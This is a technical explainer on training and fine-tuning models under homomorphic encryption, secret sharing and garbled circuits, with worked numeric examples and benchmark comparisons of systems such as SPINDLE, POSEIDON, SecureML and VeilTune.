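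For a model this simple, A can use algebra to do one multiplication instead of two. The new weight is w − 0.3 × (3w − 5), which equals 0.1w + 1.5, and A can work out 0.1 and 1.5 from its own data beforehand. This shortcut fails for most useful models because they contain operations other than additions and multiplications by known numbers.

### Polynomials in place of activation functions

To predict whether a patient will return, the hospitals need a probability. Logistic regression produces one by adding up the weighted inputs and passing the total, z, through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which always lies between 0 and 1. Neural networks apply a function such as ReLU after each layer. CKKS can only add and multiply, so it cannot evaluate these activation functions directly, and designers replace them with polynomials.

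One cubic that follows the sigmoid reasonably well between −8 and 8 is

0.5 + 0.15z − 0.0016z³

At z = 2, the approximation gives 0.79, where the sigmoid gives 0.88. At z = 16 it gives −3.65, which is not a valid probability. The designer therefore has to know roughly how large z will get, although nobody can see z during training. Froelicher and colleagues suggest estimating the range from synthetic data or from the smallest and largest inputs that any participant holds.

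A polynomial of higher degree fits better but uses more levels. Each multiplication can at most double the degree, so a cubic needs two levels and a polynomial of degree seven needs three. Sav and colleagues count nine levels for each layer of a neural network with a cubic activation function, four for the forward pass and five for the gradient. A three-layer network therefore needs up to 27 levels per training step, whereas POSEIDON's ciphertexts start with six.

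### Bootstrapping

When the levels run out, bootstrapping restores them without decrypting anything. Suppose a ciphertext's modulus has shrunk to 1,000 and its hidden value is 16. The computer treats the ciphertext as if it had a much larger modulus. Multiples of 1,000 then no longer count as zero, so the hidden value becomes 16 plus some unknown multiple of 1,000, such as 3,016.

To get back to 16, the computer has to take the remainder after division by 1,000. That isn't a polynomial either, but a sine wave comes close, because it repeats every 1,000 and is almost straight near zero:

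(1,000 / 2π) × sin(2π × 3,016 / 1,000) = 15.97

The computer evaluates a polynomial approximation of this sine on the ciphertext. The calculation uses up some of the levels it has just restored, and it is slow. Froelicher and colleagues cite a 2020 method that took 26 seconds for one ciphertext holding 8,192 values. As Pirillo and Colombo (2025) point out in *ReBoot*, the calculation also leaves the accumulated noise in place, so errors keep growing even if the levels never run out.

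### Moving values within a ciphertext

CKKS packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and multiplies them position by position. But computing a prediction requires adding several products that sit in different positions. The only way to line them up is to rotate the ciphertext, which shifts every value by the same number of places.

Suppose the hidden weights are 5 and 6, and a hospital has two patients with laboratory values (3, 1) and (2, 4). The correct totals are 3 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 21 and 2 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 34. If the hospital packs the values patient by patient, the calculation looks like this:

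| Operation | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply (3, 1, 2, 4) by (5, 6, 5, 6) | 15 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Rotate left by one | 6 | 10 | 24 | 15 |
| Add the two rows | 21 | 16 | 34 | 39 |
| Multiply by (1, 0, 1, 0) | 21 | 0 | 34 | 0 |

The last step removes the meaningless sums in positions 2 and 4, and it uses an extra level. The hospital can avoid using that level by packing the values along the diagonals of the patient table. It multiplies (3, 4) by the weights (5, 6) to get (15, 24), then (1, 2) by the rotated weights (6, 5) to get (6, 10). These add up to (21, 34), with nothing to remove. This layout usually needs more multiplications, but a computer can run them in parallel. SPINDLE chooses between the two layouts based on the number of inputs, the batch size and the processor threads available.

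Rotations are slow. In SPINDLE's benchmarks, one took 80 milliseconds, compared with 3 for multiplying a ciphertext by known numbers and 0.7 for an addition. POSEIDON avoids some rotations by packing the weights of one layer by rows and those of the next by columns, so that each layer's output is already where the next layer needs it.

### How SPINDLE trains

SPINDLE has no separate server. The participants form a tree, and one of them, at the root, keeps the encrypted global model.

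1. The participants jointly create a public key and split the private key so that decryption needs all of them.
2. Each participant takes several gradient steps on the encrypted weights, using its own unencrypted records.
3. It adds a fresh encryption of zero to the result. Otherwise, someone who compared the ciphertexts before and after training might learn something about the records.
4. It adds its encrypted weights to those from the branches below and passes the sum up the tree.
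5. The root updates the encrypted global model and sends it back down.

Bootstrapping also becomes a joint calculation, which is much faster than the sine method. The hospitals can refresh the encrypted sum from the threshold-decryption example this way. Its ciphertext had two parts, u = 7,401 and v = 5,179, and a modulus of 10,000. It hides 1,342, which is the total of 134 at a scale of 10, plus noise. The hospitals want a ciphertext of the same number with a modulus of 1,000,000. They agree on a new random part, 123,456, and each picks a secret mask.

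| | Key | Mask | 7,401 × key − mask, modulo 10,000 | 123,456 × key − mask, modulo 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 12 | 2,100 | 6,712 | 479,372 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 1,500 | 6,520 | 467,620 |
| Hospital C | 5 | 3,020 | 3,985 | 614,260 |
| Sum | 37 | 6,620 | 7,217 | 561,252 |

Each hospital sends only the last two numbers in its row. Whoever combines them subtracts 7,217 from 5,179 and gets 7,962 modulo 10,000, which is the hidden value plus all three masks. Adding 561,252 removes the masks and gives 569,214. The new ciphertext is the pair (123,456, 569,214). It still encrypts 1,342, because 37 × 123,456 leaves a remainder of 567,872, and 569,214 − 567,872 = 1,342.

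If B and C collude, they can remove their own masks from 7,962 but not A's. In practice, each hospital also adds noise to both numbers, because the difference between them would otherwise reveal its key. The masks must be far larger than the hidden value to conceal it properly. In an example from Sav and colleagues, a 55-bit value needs 183-bit masks, so the participants have to refresh a ciphertext while it still has room for numbers that long.

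With 40 participants, SPINDLE's joint bootstrapping took 0.6 seconds instead of 26. In POSEIDON, the participants can also rearrange the packed numbers while the value is masked, with almost no extra work, because rotating the masked value and its masks separately gives the same result as rotating the value itself.

### Accuracy and running times

Both groups tested their systems with ten participants and split each dataset among them evenly and at random. SPINDLE ran on five servers and POSEIDON on ten, each with a 12-core Intel Xeon E5-2680 v3 processor and 256 GB of memory. The table compares the encrypted model with one trained on all the data without encryption and one that a single participant trained on its own tenth of the data.

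| System and data | All data, unencrypted | One participant alone | Encrypted | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINDLE, breast tumours | 96.2% | 92.2% | 96.2% | 3 s |
| SPINDLE, epileptic seizures | 84.2% | 83.8% | 83.9% | 53 s |
| SPINDLE, handwritten digits | 85.6% | 82.7% | 85.2% | 3 min |
| POSEIDON, breast tumours | 97.8% | 93.9% | 96.9% | 1.5 min |
| POSEIDON, epileptic seizures | 93.6% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 14 min |
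| POSEIDON, credit defaults | 81.4% | 79.6% | 80.2% | 9 min |
| POSEIDON, handwritten digits | 92.1% | 87.8% | 89.9% | 88 min |

Encryption reduces accuracy only slightly. On the seizure data, POSEIDON lost 2.4 points to the polynomial activation functions, and the encrypted version was only 0.7 points less accurate than an unencrypted distributed one. But the participants did just half a point better than if each had trained alone, which hardly justifies the effort. Joint training helps more when each participant has less data. SPINDLE scales well with the number of participants because they work in parallel. It trained a logistic regression on a million records from 160 participants in under three minutes.

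POSEIDON's networks in this table have fewer than 60,000 weights. For larger image classifiers, Sav and colleagues estimated the training time from shorter measurements. For the two CIFAR datasets, which contain small colour photographs, they found the accuracy by simulating the system without encryption. With 50 participants, a network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would take about a week to train and reach 52% to 61% accuracy, depending on its design. A network for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 would take 58 days and reach 41%, compared with 8% for a participant working alone.

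These times are for a fast local network with a delay of 0.17 milliseconds. Every joint bootstrapping needs a round of messages, which would take hundreds of times longer between hospitals on different continents. All participants must also be online whenever a ciphertext needs refreshing. Froelicher and colleagues suggest a threshold key, which would let training continue if some participants dropped out.

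### Collusion, cheating and a model nobody can inspect

SPINDLE and POSEIDON keep the model and each honest participant's data private even if all the other participants collude. But both systems assume that participants are semi-honest. A malicious participant could ruin the model by sending a wrong share during bootstrapping, and the others could not tell from the resulting ciphertext, which would look random either way. Sav and colleagues suggest preventing this with zero-knowledge proofs and repeated computation, but leave the added overhead to future work.

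Encryption also prevents honest participants from seeing whether training is going well. By default, POSEIDON stops training after a fixed number of passes through the data. Sav and colleagues suggest that the participants could instead jointly decrypt the average error on records set aside for testing. That would show when to stop, but not whose poor data had caused a problem.

*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes decrypting copies of the model with random noise added, while training continues on the exact encrypted weights. On a dataset of handwritten characters, the final model had a test loss of 1.09, compared with 2.37 when participants added noise to every update instead. In attack-based estimates, it also appeared to leak less about the training data. But each decrypted copy reveals a little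 more, and gives everyone who sees it an approximate version of the model.

### Encrypted training on a single server

More recent work has sped up encrypted training in a different arrangement, where one data owner sends encrypted records to one server. The server trains the network without the owner's help, so it cannot use joint bootstrapping. Pirillo and Colombo's system, ReBoot, trains networks this way with CKKS and reduces the number of levels in three ways.

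ReBoot replaces ReLU with z² + z, which needs one multiplication. Its packing alternates between two layouts from layer to layer, much as POSEIDON's does. In ordinary training, the error at the network's output travels back through every layer, and each layer adds multiplications to the same chain. ReBoot instead gives each layer its own small classifier, which makes a prediction and sends the error back only through that layer, so the chain for computing a gradient doesn't grow as the network gets deeper.

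Pirillo and Colombo report that ReBoot is about as accurate as unencrypted training on image and tabular data. It was up to 6.8 points more accurate and up to 8.8 times faster than earlier encrypted neural networks. It hides both the data and the model from the server, but the data owner holds the only key and can read everything. Several hospitals could use ReBoot together only if they uploaded all their records encrypted and split the key, but once the key was split, they could use the faster joint bootstrapping instead.

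### Fine-tuning language models

Nobody trains a whole language model under encryption. The systems described as encrypted fine-tuning start from a public model and encrypt only a small part of the computation, which varies by system.

*Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) adapts Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, using LoRA's small add-on matrices. A data owner runs the training and sends encrypted values to remote computers, which do most of the calculations with the original weights. Encryption hides the owner's data and gradients from those computers. The original weights are public, and because there is only one data owner, there are no peers to hide a model from.

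In *SHE-LoRA* (2025), several participants jointly train LoRA matrices. They encrypt only selected parameters, which makes the method a form of partially encrypted aggregation. All participants receive the combined result in each round and can read the model.

*HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, October 2026) comes closest to keeping a fine-tuned model hidden from peers. Sav also led the work on POSEIDON, but *HE-OFT* calls training under encryption "impractical at this scale". Each participant instead trains without encryption and contributes once.

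All participants start from the same public model. Each trains a LoRA add-on, which it keeps to itself, and a head, the final layer that turns the model's internal features into a score for each class. It then encrypts the changes to its head and uploads them. For each class, the server averages the changes, weighted by how many examples each participant has. If participant A has one example of a diagnosis, B has four and C has none, A's change counts for a fifth and B's for four fifths. Even the total of five stays encrypted, because A and C could together subtract their own counts from it to learn B's.

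The shared head is the only part of the model that exists solely in encrypted form. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it has 76,800 weights. To use it, a participant computes the features of its own unencrypted text or image, encrypts them and sends them to the server. The server calculates the encrypted scores and finds the highest. The participants then jointly re-encrypt the winning label so that only the participant who asked can read it. They don't return the scores, because anyone with 769 sets of scores could work out the head with ordinary algebra.

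Kanpak and colleagues tested this approach on four text tasks and one image task. Accuracy was 61% to 79%, compared with 20% to 48% for a participant working alone. This was 85% to 96% of the accuracy the same participants could achieve by sharing the finished model openly. Training takes little compute, but each prediction took 7 to 29 minutes on one processor core, or one to four minutes with a graphics processor.

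The tested version of the system used much less smudging noise than its security proof requires, and a secure version would need a larger modulus and run more slowly. The system also needs an honest server, because a dishonest one could submit part of the encrypted head in place of a label. Kanpak and colleagues prove that participants cannot recognise the swap from the ciphertext alone. In a task with four classes, the whole head fits into one ciphertext, so a single such request could reveal it.

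This argument applies to any system in which participants help to decrypt whatever they are given, including SPINDLE and POSEIDON when they answer queries. Kanpak and colleagues suggest that participants could repeat the server's calculation and compare the resulting ciphertexts bit by bit, or that the server could prove it did the right calculation, but HE-OFT does not yet include either check.

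*Operator-Theoretic Framework for Gradient-Free Federated Learning* (Kumar, Brucker and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need to encrypt gradients by training without them. Participants also start from a fixed public model, but send short numerical summaries of their data instead of weights. The method uses homomorphic encryption only when making predictions with the result.

### What size of model runs under encryption

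Google's HEIR compiler turns an ordinary program into one that works on encrypted data. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) reports running times for four models on a single processor thread, which indicate the current practical limits. The smallest model, which detects credit card fraud, takes 82 inputs and has layers of 128, 64 and 2 units, or about 19,000 weights. One prediction took 2 seconds, compared with 0.5 milliseconds without encryption, a 4,000-fold slowdown.

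Under encryption, a detector of unusual network traffic took 30 seconds to run, a recommendation model took 5 minutes, and a ten-layer network that detects a spoken keyword took 20 minutes. They needed 60 to 90 GB of memory. Kun's colleagues cut the recommendation model's time to about half a second by using a graphics processor. That is still 50 times slower than the unencrypted version on an ordinary processor.

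These figures are for an easier task than the one the hospitals face. HEIR's examples use trained models and encrypt the customer's data but not the weights. If the weights are encrypted too, every layer after the first has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts. In SPINDLE's benchmarks, such a multiplication took about 73 milliseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number. Training also requires calculating gradients and repeating the whole process thousands of times. A language model with seven billion weights is also more than 300,000 times the size of the fraud detector.

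### Trusted hardware and split weights

Ordinary encryption cannot replace homomorphic encryption, because a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. *LoREnc* (2026) makes this point about models on phones and similar devices, where the decrypted weights would end up in memory. Two other approaches keep working weights away from peers, and both can be much faster than homomorphic encryption.

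Trusted hardware trains the model on unencrypted numbers inside a sealed region of each participant's processor. The participants have to trust the manufacturer's design and its method of confirming which code is running. They also have to trust that no peer can break into the sealed region of its own machine, which it can examine for as long as it likes. A single successful break exposes the whole model. Froelicher and colleagues mention an earlier system that combined homomorphic encryption with SGX, Intel's version of such hardware, to train logistic regressions in the cloud.

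The other approach uses secret sharing to split every weight among several servers. For example, a weight of 16 can be split into 71 and 45, which add up to 16 modulo 100. To multiply the weight by 3, each of the two servers triples its own piece modulo 100. They get 13 and 35, which add up to 48. Multiplying two split numbers requires the servers to exchange messages, but it takes no heavy cryptography. The participants have to trust that the servers do not collude. In a typical system with three servers, any two can recover the model. The training data also leave the hospitals in split form, which their regulators may not allow.

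Sav and colleagues compared POSEIDON with three systems of this kind on the same digit-recognition network. POSEIDON took 73 hours to train it with three participants. FALCON and SecureNN, which use three servers, took 34 and 62 minutes respectively, while SecureML, an older system with two servers, took 82 hours. The comparison is rough because the systems work so differently, but POSEIDON took about 130 times as long as FALCON and 70 times as long as SecureNN, which is a lot of extra time to avoid having to trust two of three servers.

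A simpler kind of split withholds part of the model from the participants. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) leaves the public language model with the user and keeps the fine-tuned LoRA matrices on a server, so the user never holds the part worth stealing. In collaborative learning, however, the participants would have to trust the server with that part.

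## Garbled circuits in model training

Servers that hold a model in pieces can add and multiply efficiently, but activation functions such as ReLU also require comparing numbers, which CKKS can only approximate. A garbled circuit compares them exactly because it works on single bits, and any calculation on fixed-length numbers can be broken down into simple bit operations called gates. The two relevant gates are AND, which gives 1 only if both input bits are 1, and XOR, which gives 1 only if they differ. Andrew Yao introduced garbled circuits in the 1980s.

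### One AND gate

Suppose hospitals A and B want to know whether both have treated a patient with a certain rare disease. Each has one bit, 1 for yes, and both bits are 1. Hospital A, the garbler, prepares an encrypted AND gate. Hospital B, the evaluator, works out the result.

A starts by picking two random numbers, called labels, for each wire of the gate. One label stands for 0 and the other for 1. Each pair has one even and one odd label, and A decides at random which of them stands for 0.

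| Wire | Label for 0 | Label for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A's bit | 271 | 846 |
| B's bit | 538 | 193 |
| Output | 665 | 320 |

For each of the four possible inputs, A takes the label of the correct output and adds a mask to it, modulo 1,000. The mask comes from a public scrambling function, H, whose result nobody can predict without both input labels.

| A's bit | B's bit | Input labels | Mask from H | Output label | Row sent |
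|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 846, 538 | 133 | 665 | 798 |
| 1 | 1 | 846, 193 | 781 | 320 | 101 |
| 0 | 0 | 271, 538 | 412 | 665 | 77 |
| 0 | 1 | 271, 193 | 905 | 665 | 570 |

A sorts the rows by whether their input labels are even or odd, from even-even to odd-odd. To B this is a random shuffle, since A assigned even and odd at random. The two hospitals then proceed as follows:

1. A sends B the last column and the label for its own bit, 846. B cannot tell whether 846 stands for 0 or 1.
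2. B gets the label for its own bit, 193, through oblivious transfer, which keeps A from learning which label B took.
3. B's labels are even and odd, so it needs the second row, 101. It computes the mask, 781, and subtracts it, which leaves 320.
4. A tells B that an even output label means 1. B now knows the answer and can pass it on.

B cannot open any other row, because each needs a label that B does not have, and real labels are 128 bits long, which is too long to guess. B does learn from the answer that A's bit is 1. If B's bit had been 0, the answer would have been 0 whatever A's bit was, and B would have learned nothing about A.

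### Oblivious transfer

If A sent B both labels for B's wire, B could evaluate the gate for both inputs and work out A's bit. If B asked for the label it wanted, A would learn B's bit. Oblivious transfer avoids both problems, and Paillier encryption is one simple way to do it. B encrypts its bit, b, with its own public key and sends it to A. Without decrypting it, A multiplies the bit by −345, adds 538 and mixes in fresh randomness, which produces an encryption of 538 − 345b. B decrypts this to get its label, which is 538 if b is 0 or 193 if b is 1.

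Oblivious transfer (OT) relies on slow public-key operations, and the evaluator needs one transfer for every bit of its input. OT extension uses a small, fixed number of these slow transfers to produce millions of fast ones.

### Connecting gates and adding parties

Suppose A also has a bit that records whether it has permission to discuss the case, and the hospitals want the final output to be 1 only if this bit is also 1. A garbles a second AND gate, using the first gate's output labels, 665 and 320, as the labels of one input wire. The permission bit's labels are 704 for 0 and 459 for 1, and the final output's labels are 118 and 947.

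B already holds 320, and A sends it 459. If H maps these two labels to 266, the matching row contains 213, which is 266 + 947 modulo 1,000. B subtracts 266 modulo 1,000 and gets 947, which A decodes as 1. A never tells B what 320 means. If the final answer had been 0, B could not have told whether A lacked a patient or lacked permission.

A circuit of any size works the same way. A can send all the gates at once, so the number of message rounds does not grow with the depth of the circuit. But each garbled circuit can be used only once, because an evaluator with both labels of a wire could open more than one row. Every training step therefore needs a new garbled circuit.

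More than two parties can also garble a circuit together. In the usual construction, each party contributes a part of every label, and each row's mask depends on all the parts. The parties compute the rows jointly, and then each can evaluate the circuit. No group missing even one party knows a complete set of labels. However, each row grows with the number of parties, and Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues note in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) that every party has to execute the circuit. Systems for many participants therefore usually give the work to two or three servers.

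### Smaller gates

With 128-bit labels, four rows take 64 bytes. The garbler can avoid sending the first row by choosing an output label that makes that row zero. In the example, A would pick 867 instead of 665, since 133 + 867 leaves 0. This reduces the gate to 48 bytes.

Kolesnikov and Schneider (2008), in *Improved Garbled Circuit*, eliminated the rows for XOR gates. The garbler picks one secret offset for the whole circuit, and the two labels of every wire differ by that offset. With four-bit labels and an offset of 1011, one wire might have 0110 for 0 and 1101 for 1, and another 1100 for 0 and 0111 for 1. B evaluates an XOR gate by XORing the two labels it holds, so A sends nothing for that gate. Inputs 0 and 0 give 1010, and so do 1 and 1, because the two offsets cancel. Inputs that differ give 0001, so the output labels also differ by 1011.

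Half gates, which Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, introduced, shrink the AND gate to two ciphertexts, or 32 bytes, while keeping XOR free. They rely on the identity

a AND b = (a AND r) XOR (a AND (b XOR r))

Here r is 1 if the label for b = 0 is odd and 0 otherwise, and only the garbler knows it. The evaluator knows b XOR r, because it is 1 exactly when the label the evaluator holds is odd. Each of the two smaller AND gates therefore has an input that one party knows, so it needs only one 16-byte ciphertext. The XOR that joins them needs no ciphertext.

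Zahur and colleagues also proved that no scheme built from the techniques then known could do better. Rosulek and Roy, in *Three Halves Make a Whole?*, avoided this limit by splitting each label in half and computing the halves separately. Their AND gate takes 197 bits, or about 25 bytes, but requires up to 50% more hashing.

More recent schemes produce far smaller garbled circuits. In *Garbled Circuits with 1 Bit per Gate*, Liu, Wang and colleagues replace most of the garbled table with a short encrypted seed, which both parties expand using homomorphic operations. The garbler then sends only a one-bit correction for each gate. In *BitGC Made (More) Efficient*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a faster version that sends 5 bits for each AND gate and nothing for XOR gates. It still took two minutes on one processor core to garble a 4 KB circuit, which has about 6,400 AND gates.

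### The cost of training by garbling alone

Multiplication takes many gates in a Boolean circuit. Long multiplication of two 32-bit numbers produces one row for each bit of the second number. If the circuit keeps only the last 32 bits of the result, forming the rows takes 32 + 31 + … + 1 = 528 AND gates. Adding them up takes one AND gate for each carry, or 465. The total is 993 AND gates, or about 32 kB with half gates. Numbers with a fractional part need a somewhat larger circuit.

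Take a network for recognising handwritten digits with 784 inputs, two layers of 128 units and 10 outputs. It has

784 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 × 10 = 118,016 weights

One prediction multiplies each weight once, so the garbler has to send about 118,016 × 32 kB = 3.8 GB. Calculating the gradients takes roughly twice as many multiplications as the prediction, which brings one training step on one picture to about 11 GB. Fifteen passes over 60,000 pictures would require sending about 10 million GB. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues sped up a garbling program to about 30 gigabits a second on one core by redesigning it for a very fast local network. Even at that speed, the training would take a month.

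The 5-bit gates would reduce the traffic about 50-fold, but computation would then become the bottleneck. At 6,400 gates every two minutes, garbling one prediction would take 26 days on one core. Garbling integers directly instead of bit by bit may eventually help more. *Toward Malicious Constant-Rate 2PC via Arithmetic Garbling* (Hazay and Yang, 2024) builds on a scheme whose traffic, for large enough numbers, grows only in proportion to their length.

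Garbled comparisons need much less data than garbled multiplications. A garbled ReLU needs about one AND gate per bit of its input, which comes to roughly 1 kB per ReLU, so all 256 ReLUs in this network add about 0.3 MB to the 3.8 GB. It therefore makes sense to garble the comparisons and use another method for the multiplications.

Early systems did not split the work this way. *SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) describes two that fitted linear regressions by solving a system of equations inside a garbled circuit. With 500 inputs, the circuit had more than 100 billion gates and took up 3,000 GB.

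### How SecureML combines shares and garbling

SecureML has two servers train the model and assumes that they do not collude. The participants secret-share their records between the servers and can then go offline. The servers start from random shares of each weight, so neither knows even the initial model. After training, they can reconstruct the model for the participants or keep it in shares and use it to answer queries. A single semi-honest server learns nothing beyond the agreed output, even if it colludes with some participants.

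**Multiplication.** Before training, the servers obtain pieces of two random numbers and of their product, together called a multiplication triple. Suppose the numbers are 637 and 208, whose product leaves 496 modulo 1,000. To multiply a hidden weight of 16 by a hidden laboratory value of 3, the servers reveal two differences to each other:

16 − 637 = 379 and 3 − 208 = 795 (modulo 1,000)

These look random, because neither server knows 637 or 208. The product of 16 and 3 is then (379 + 637) × (795 + 208), which expands to

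379 × 795 + 379 × 208 + 795 × 637 + 496

The terms leave remainders of 305, 832, 415 and 496, which add up to 2,048 and leave a remainder of 48. Each server multiplies its pieces of 208 and 637 by the revealed numbers and adds its piece of 496. One server also adds 305. The servers then hold pieces of 48.

Each server sends two numbers per multiplication. With 64-bit numbers, the total is 32 bytes, a thousandth of the traffic for a garbled multiplication. Multiplying whole matrices takes even less, because the servers mask each entry only once. But the servers also have to make the triples. With that work included, Mohassel and Zhang measured 1.4 seconds for 100,000 multiplications on a local network, compared with 11 seconds for garbling.

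**Rounding.** Multiplying two numbers doubles the number of fractional digits, so each server drops the extra ones from its own piece of the product. The result is usually off by at most one in the last place, but very rarely it is wildly wrong. For a typical regression, Mohassel and Zhang put the chance of any such failure during the whole training run at about 1 in 4,000.

To do the comparison in a ReLU, the servers switch from shares to a garbled circuit. Suppose their shares of 48 are 994 and 54, and numbers from 500 up count as negative. The first server garbles a circuit that adds the shares modulo 1000 and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. The second server evaluates the circuit with 54 as its input.

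The servers leave the output encoded. Suppose its labels are again 665 for 0 and 320 for 1. The garbler knows that the label for 0 is odd, and the evaluator knows that the label it holds is even. The hidden bit is 1 exactly when these parities differ, so each server has one piece of the bit and neither can read it alone.

The servers then use oblivious transfer to return to ordinary shares. The garbler picks a random number, 350, and offers two messages: 344 (994 + 350, modulo 1000) for an even label and 350 for an odd one. The evaluator's label is even, so it takes 344 without revealing its choice. The garbler keeps −350, or 650, and the two shares add up to 994, the garbler's original piece. If the number had been negative, the evaluator would have received 350, and the shares would have added up to zero. The servers then swap roles and repeat this for the other piece, 54.

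Because garbled circuits compute comparisons efficiently, Mohassel and Zhang could also replace the sigmoid with a function that is 0 below −½, 1 above ½ and a straight line in between. In distinguishing the digit 0 from other digits, logistic regression reached 98.62% accuracy with this function, 98.64% with the sigmoid and only 84.64% with a degree-5 polynomial. They fitted their polynomials over a narrow range, which probably understated how accurate polynomials can be. SPINDLE's encrypted regressions lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on three datasets.

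### What SecureML achieved

Mohassel and Zhang trained the network with 118,016 weights on 60,000 pictures of digits, using two Amazon servers with 60 GB of memory each, on a local network with a bandwidth of 1 GB per second. The triples are made in an offline phase, which does not require the data, and the network is trained in an online phase. Either the servers make the triples using oblivious transfer, or the participants make them, which is much faster but safe only if no participant colludes with a server.

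| Hidden layers | Who makes the triples | Offline | Online | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled ReLU | Servers | about 290,000 s | 4,240 s | about 82 hours |
| Square | Servers | about 320,000 s | 653 s | about 89 hours |
| Garbled ReLU | Participants | 14,951 s | 10,332 s | 7.0 hours |
| Square | Participants | 16,784 s | 4,260 s | 5.8 hours |

Mohassel and Zhang's headline training times, 21,000 seconds in total and 653 seconds online, come from different versions of their system. The 653 seconds exclude preparation, which they extrapolated would take more than three days. The version that takes 21,000 seconds additionally assumes that participants and servers do not collude. Both versions replace the ReLUs in the hidden layers with the square function and use garbled circuits only for the output layer.

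When Sav and colleagues compared POSEIDON with SecureML, they cited 82 hours for SecureML, which matches the version in the first row. SecureML needs only 7 hours if the participants can be trusted to make the triples, while POSEIDON needs 73.

Accuracy was 93.4% with ReLU and 93.1% with squares, while ordinary training of the same network reached 94.5%. One step with ReLU took 31 seconds online and about 2,200 seconds offline over a connection between the eastern and western United States. At that rate, about 7,000 steps would take two and a half days online and about six months offline.

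### Why later systems dropped garbling

SecureML used garbling only for comparisons and for the divisions in its output layer, yet garbling dominated the online phase. Replacing the ReLUs in the hidden layers with the square function made that phase 6.5 times faster. Several later systems, including SecureNN and FALCON, therefore do comparisons on secret shares instead of with garbled circuits.

They can do so by splitting each bit into two pieces that XOR to it. XOR gates then need no messages, and an AND gate is a multiplication modulo 2, which the servers can do with a triple. Each server sends two bits, so the gate takes 4 bits of traffic instead of the 256 in a half gate. But the servers have to wait for each other's messages before starting the next layer of gates.

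This drawback is limited in training because the number of rounds in a comparison grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits, and thousands of ReLUs can share the same rounds. Garbling, however, requires sending separate data for each ReLU. On a fast local network, sending fewer bytes usually matters more than using fewer rounds. Garbling can still be competitive over long distances.

In *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a company fine-tunes RoBERTa-large, a public language model, by training a LoRA add-on on another party's data. The add-on must stay hidden from the data owner, and the data from the company. The two parties therefore compute every step, including the gradients, on shares and reveal only the finished add-on to the company.

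This strictness appears to be necessary. Earlier systems also kept the add-on with the company but showed the data owner some intermediate results. Xie and colleagues found that the model's internal features for a single batch of 32 examples were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. When the data owner saw only the scores for each class, the copy agreed on about 94%, though this is less impressive because a model that the data owner trained alone agreed on up to 92% in the easier tasks.

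VeilTune came within 0.3 to 1.7 points of the accuracy of unencrypted training. Training a model to classify film reviews took 2.5 hours on a local network and 28 hours on a slower connection. Each party sent 3.9 TB, which is a lot for 150 steps on 32 short examples. With shares, matrix multiplications are no longer the most demanding part, partly because the base model's weights are public. Nearly all the traffic comes from functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

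Rounding failures, which are rare in SecureML, also become common at this scale because each step rounds millions of numbers. They corrupted between a tenth and half of all steps, depending on the length of the texts. VeilTune detects the resulting extremely large gradients and cancels the step, without either party learning that it did. On one task, accuracy was 65.7% with this safeguard and 52.7%, close to guessing, without it. VeilTune also relies on a third party to supply the triples, which avoids most of SecureML's long offline phase but requires that the third party not collude with either party.

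Another way to reduce the work is to share only part of the model. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), participants who hold different information about the same people train the lower part of the network themselves, while three servers hold the upper part in shares. The participants can therefore read and copy their own lower parts, but not the upper part.

### Garbling, secret sharing and homomorphic encryption compared

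*Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (Cheerla, Ben Othmane and Morozov, 2025) ran the same tiny two-layer network, with three inputs, using both techniques on one desktop processor. The experiment tested prediction, not training.

| | Garbled circuit | CKKS |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one prediction | 0.04 s | 4.8 s |
| Largest memory use | 11 MB | 1,054 MB |
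| Data sent | 3.8 MB | 152 MB |
| Rounds of messages | 7 | 1 |
| Largest deviation from the unencrypted output | 23% | 122% |

This makes CKKS look worse than it is. Setup took nearly all of the 4.8 seconds, and each layer then took about 0.02 seconds. The network also used just three of the 8,192 positions in each ciphertext. Most of the data sent were keys, which the server can reuse, whereas each prediction needs a new garbled circuit. By Cheerla and colleagues' figures, CKKS would send less data in total than garbled circuits after about 55 predictions.

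The two versions differed in accuracy because the CKKS version replaced ReLU with a square, while the garbled version computed ReLU exactly. A real CKKS system would avoid most of this error by training the network with the replacement function from the start. With garbling, the evaluator can see the circuit's structure and can therefore tell roughly how many layers the model has.

For training, the closest comparison is between SecureML and a recent CKKS system that runs on a graphics processor. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) trained a small digit classifier on 4,800 pictures for ten passes in 49 minutes, reaching 90.35% accuracy, almost the same as without encryption. SecureML's network had about 17 times as many weights and processed 19 times as many pictures. Using garbled ReLUs and triples from the participants,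 it did roughly 330 times the work in 8.5 times as long, on ordinary processors from a decade earlier. But Mihara's system needs only one server, and nobody else has to stay online.

The following table compares the techniques more generally.

| | Garbled circuits | Secret sharing | CKKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | A few, regardless of depth | Grow with depth | One, if the server bootstraps alone |
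| Communication | 32 bytes per AND gate, or about 32 kB per multiplication | About 32 bytes per multiplication, plus the triples | Only keys, inputs and outputs |
| Computation | Light for each gate | Lightest, apart from making triples | Heaviest |
| Multiplication | Expensive | Cheap | Efficient when packed |
| Comparison | Exact, in one round | Exact, in several rounds | Approximate |

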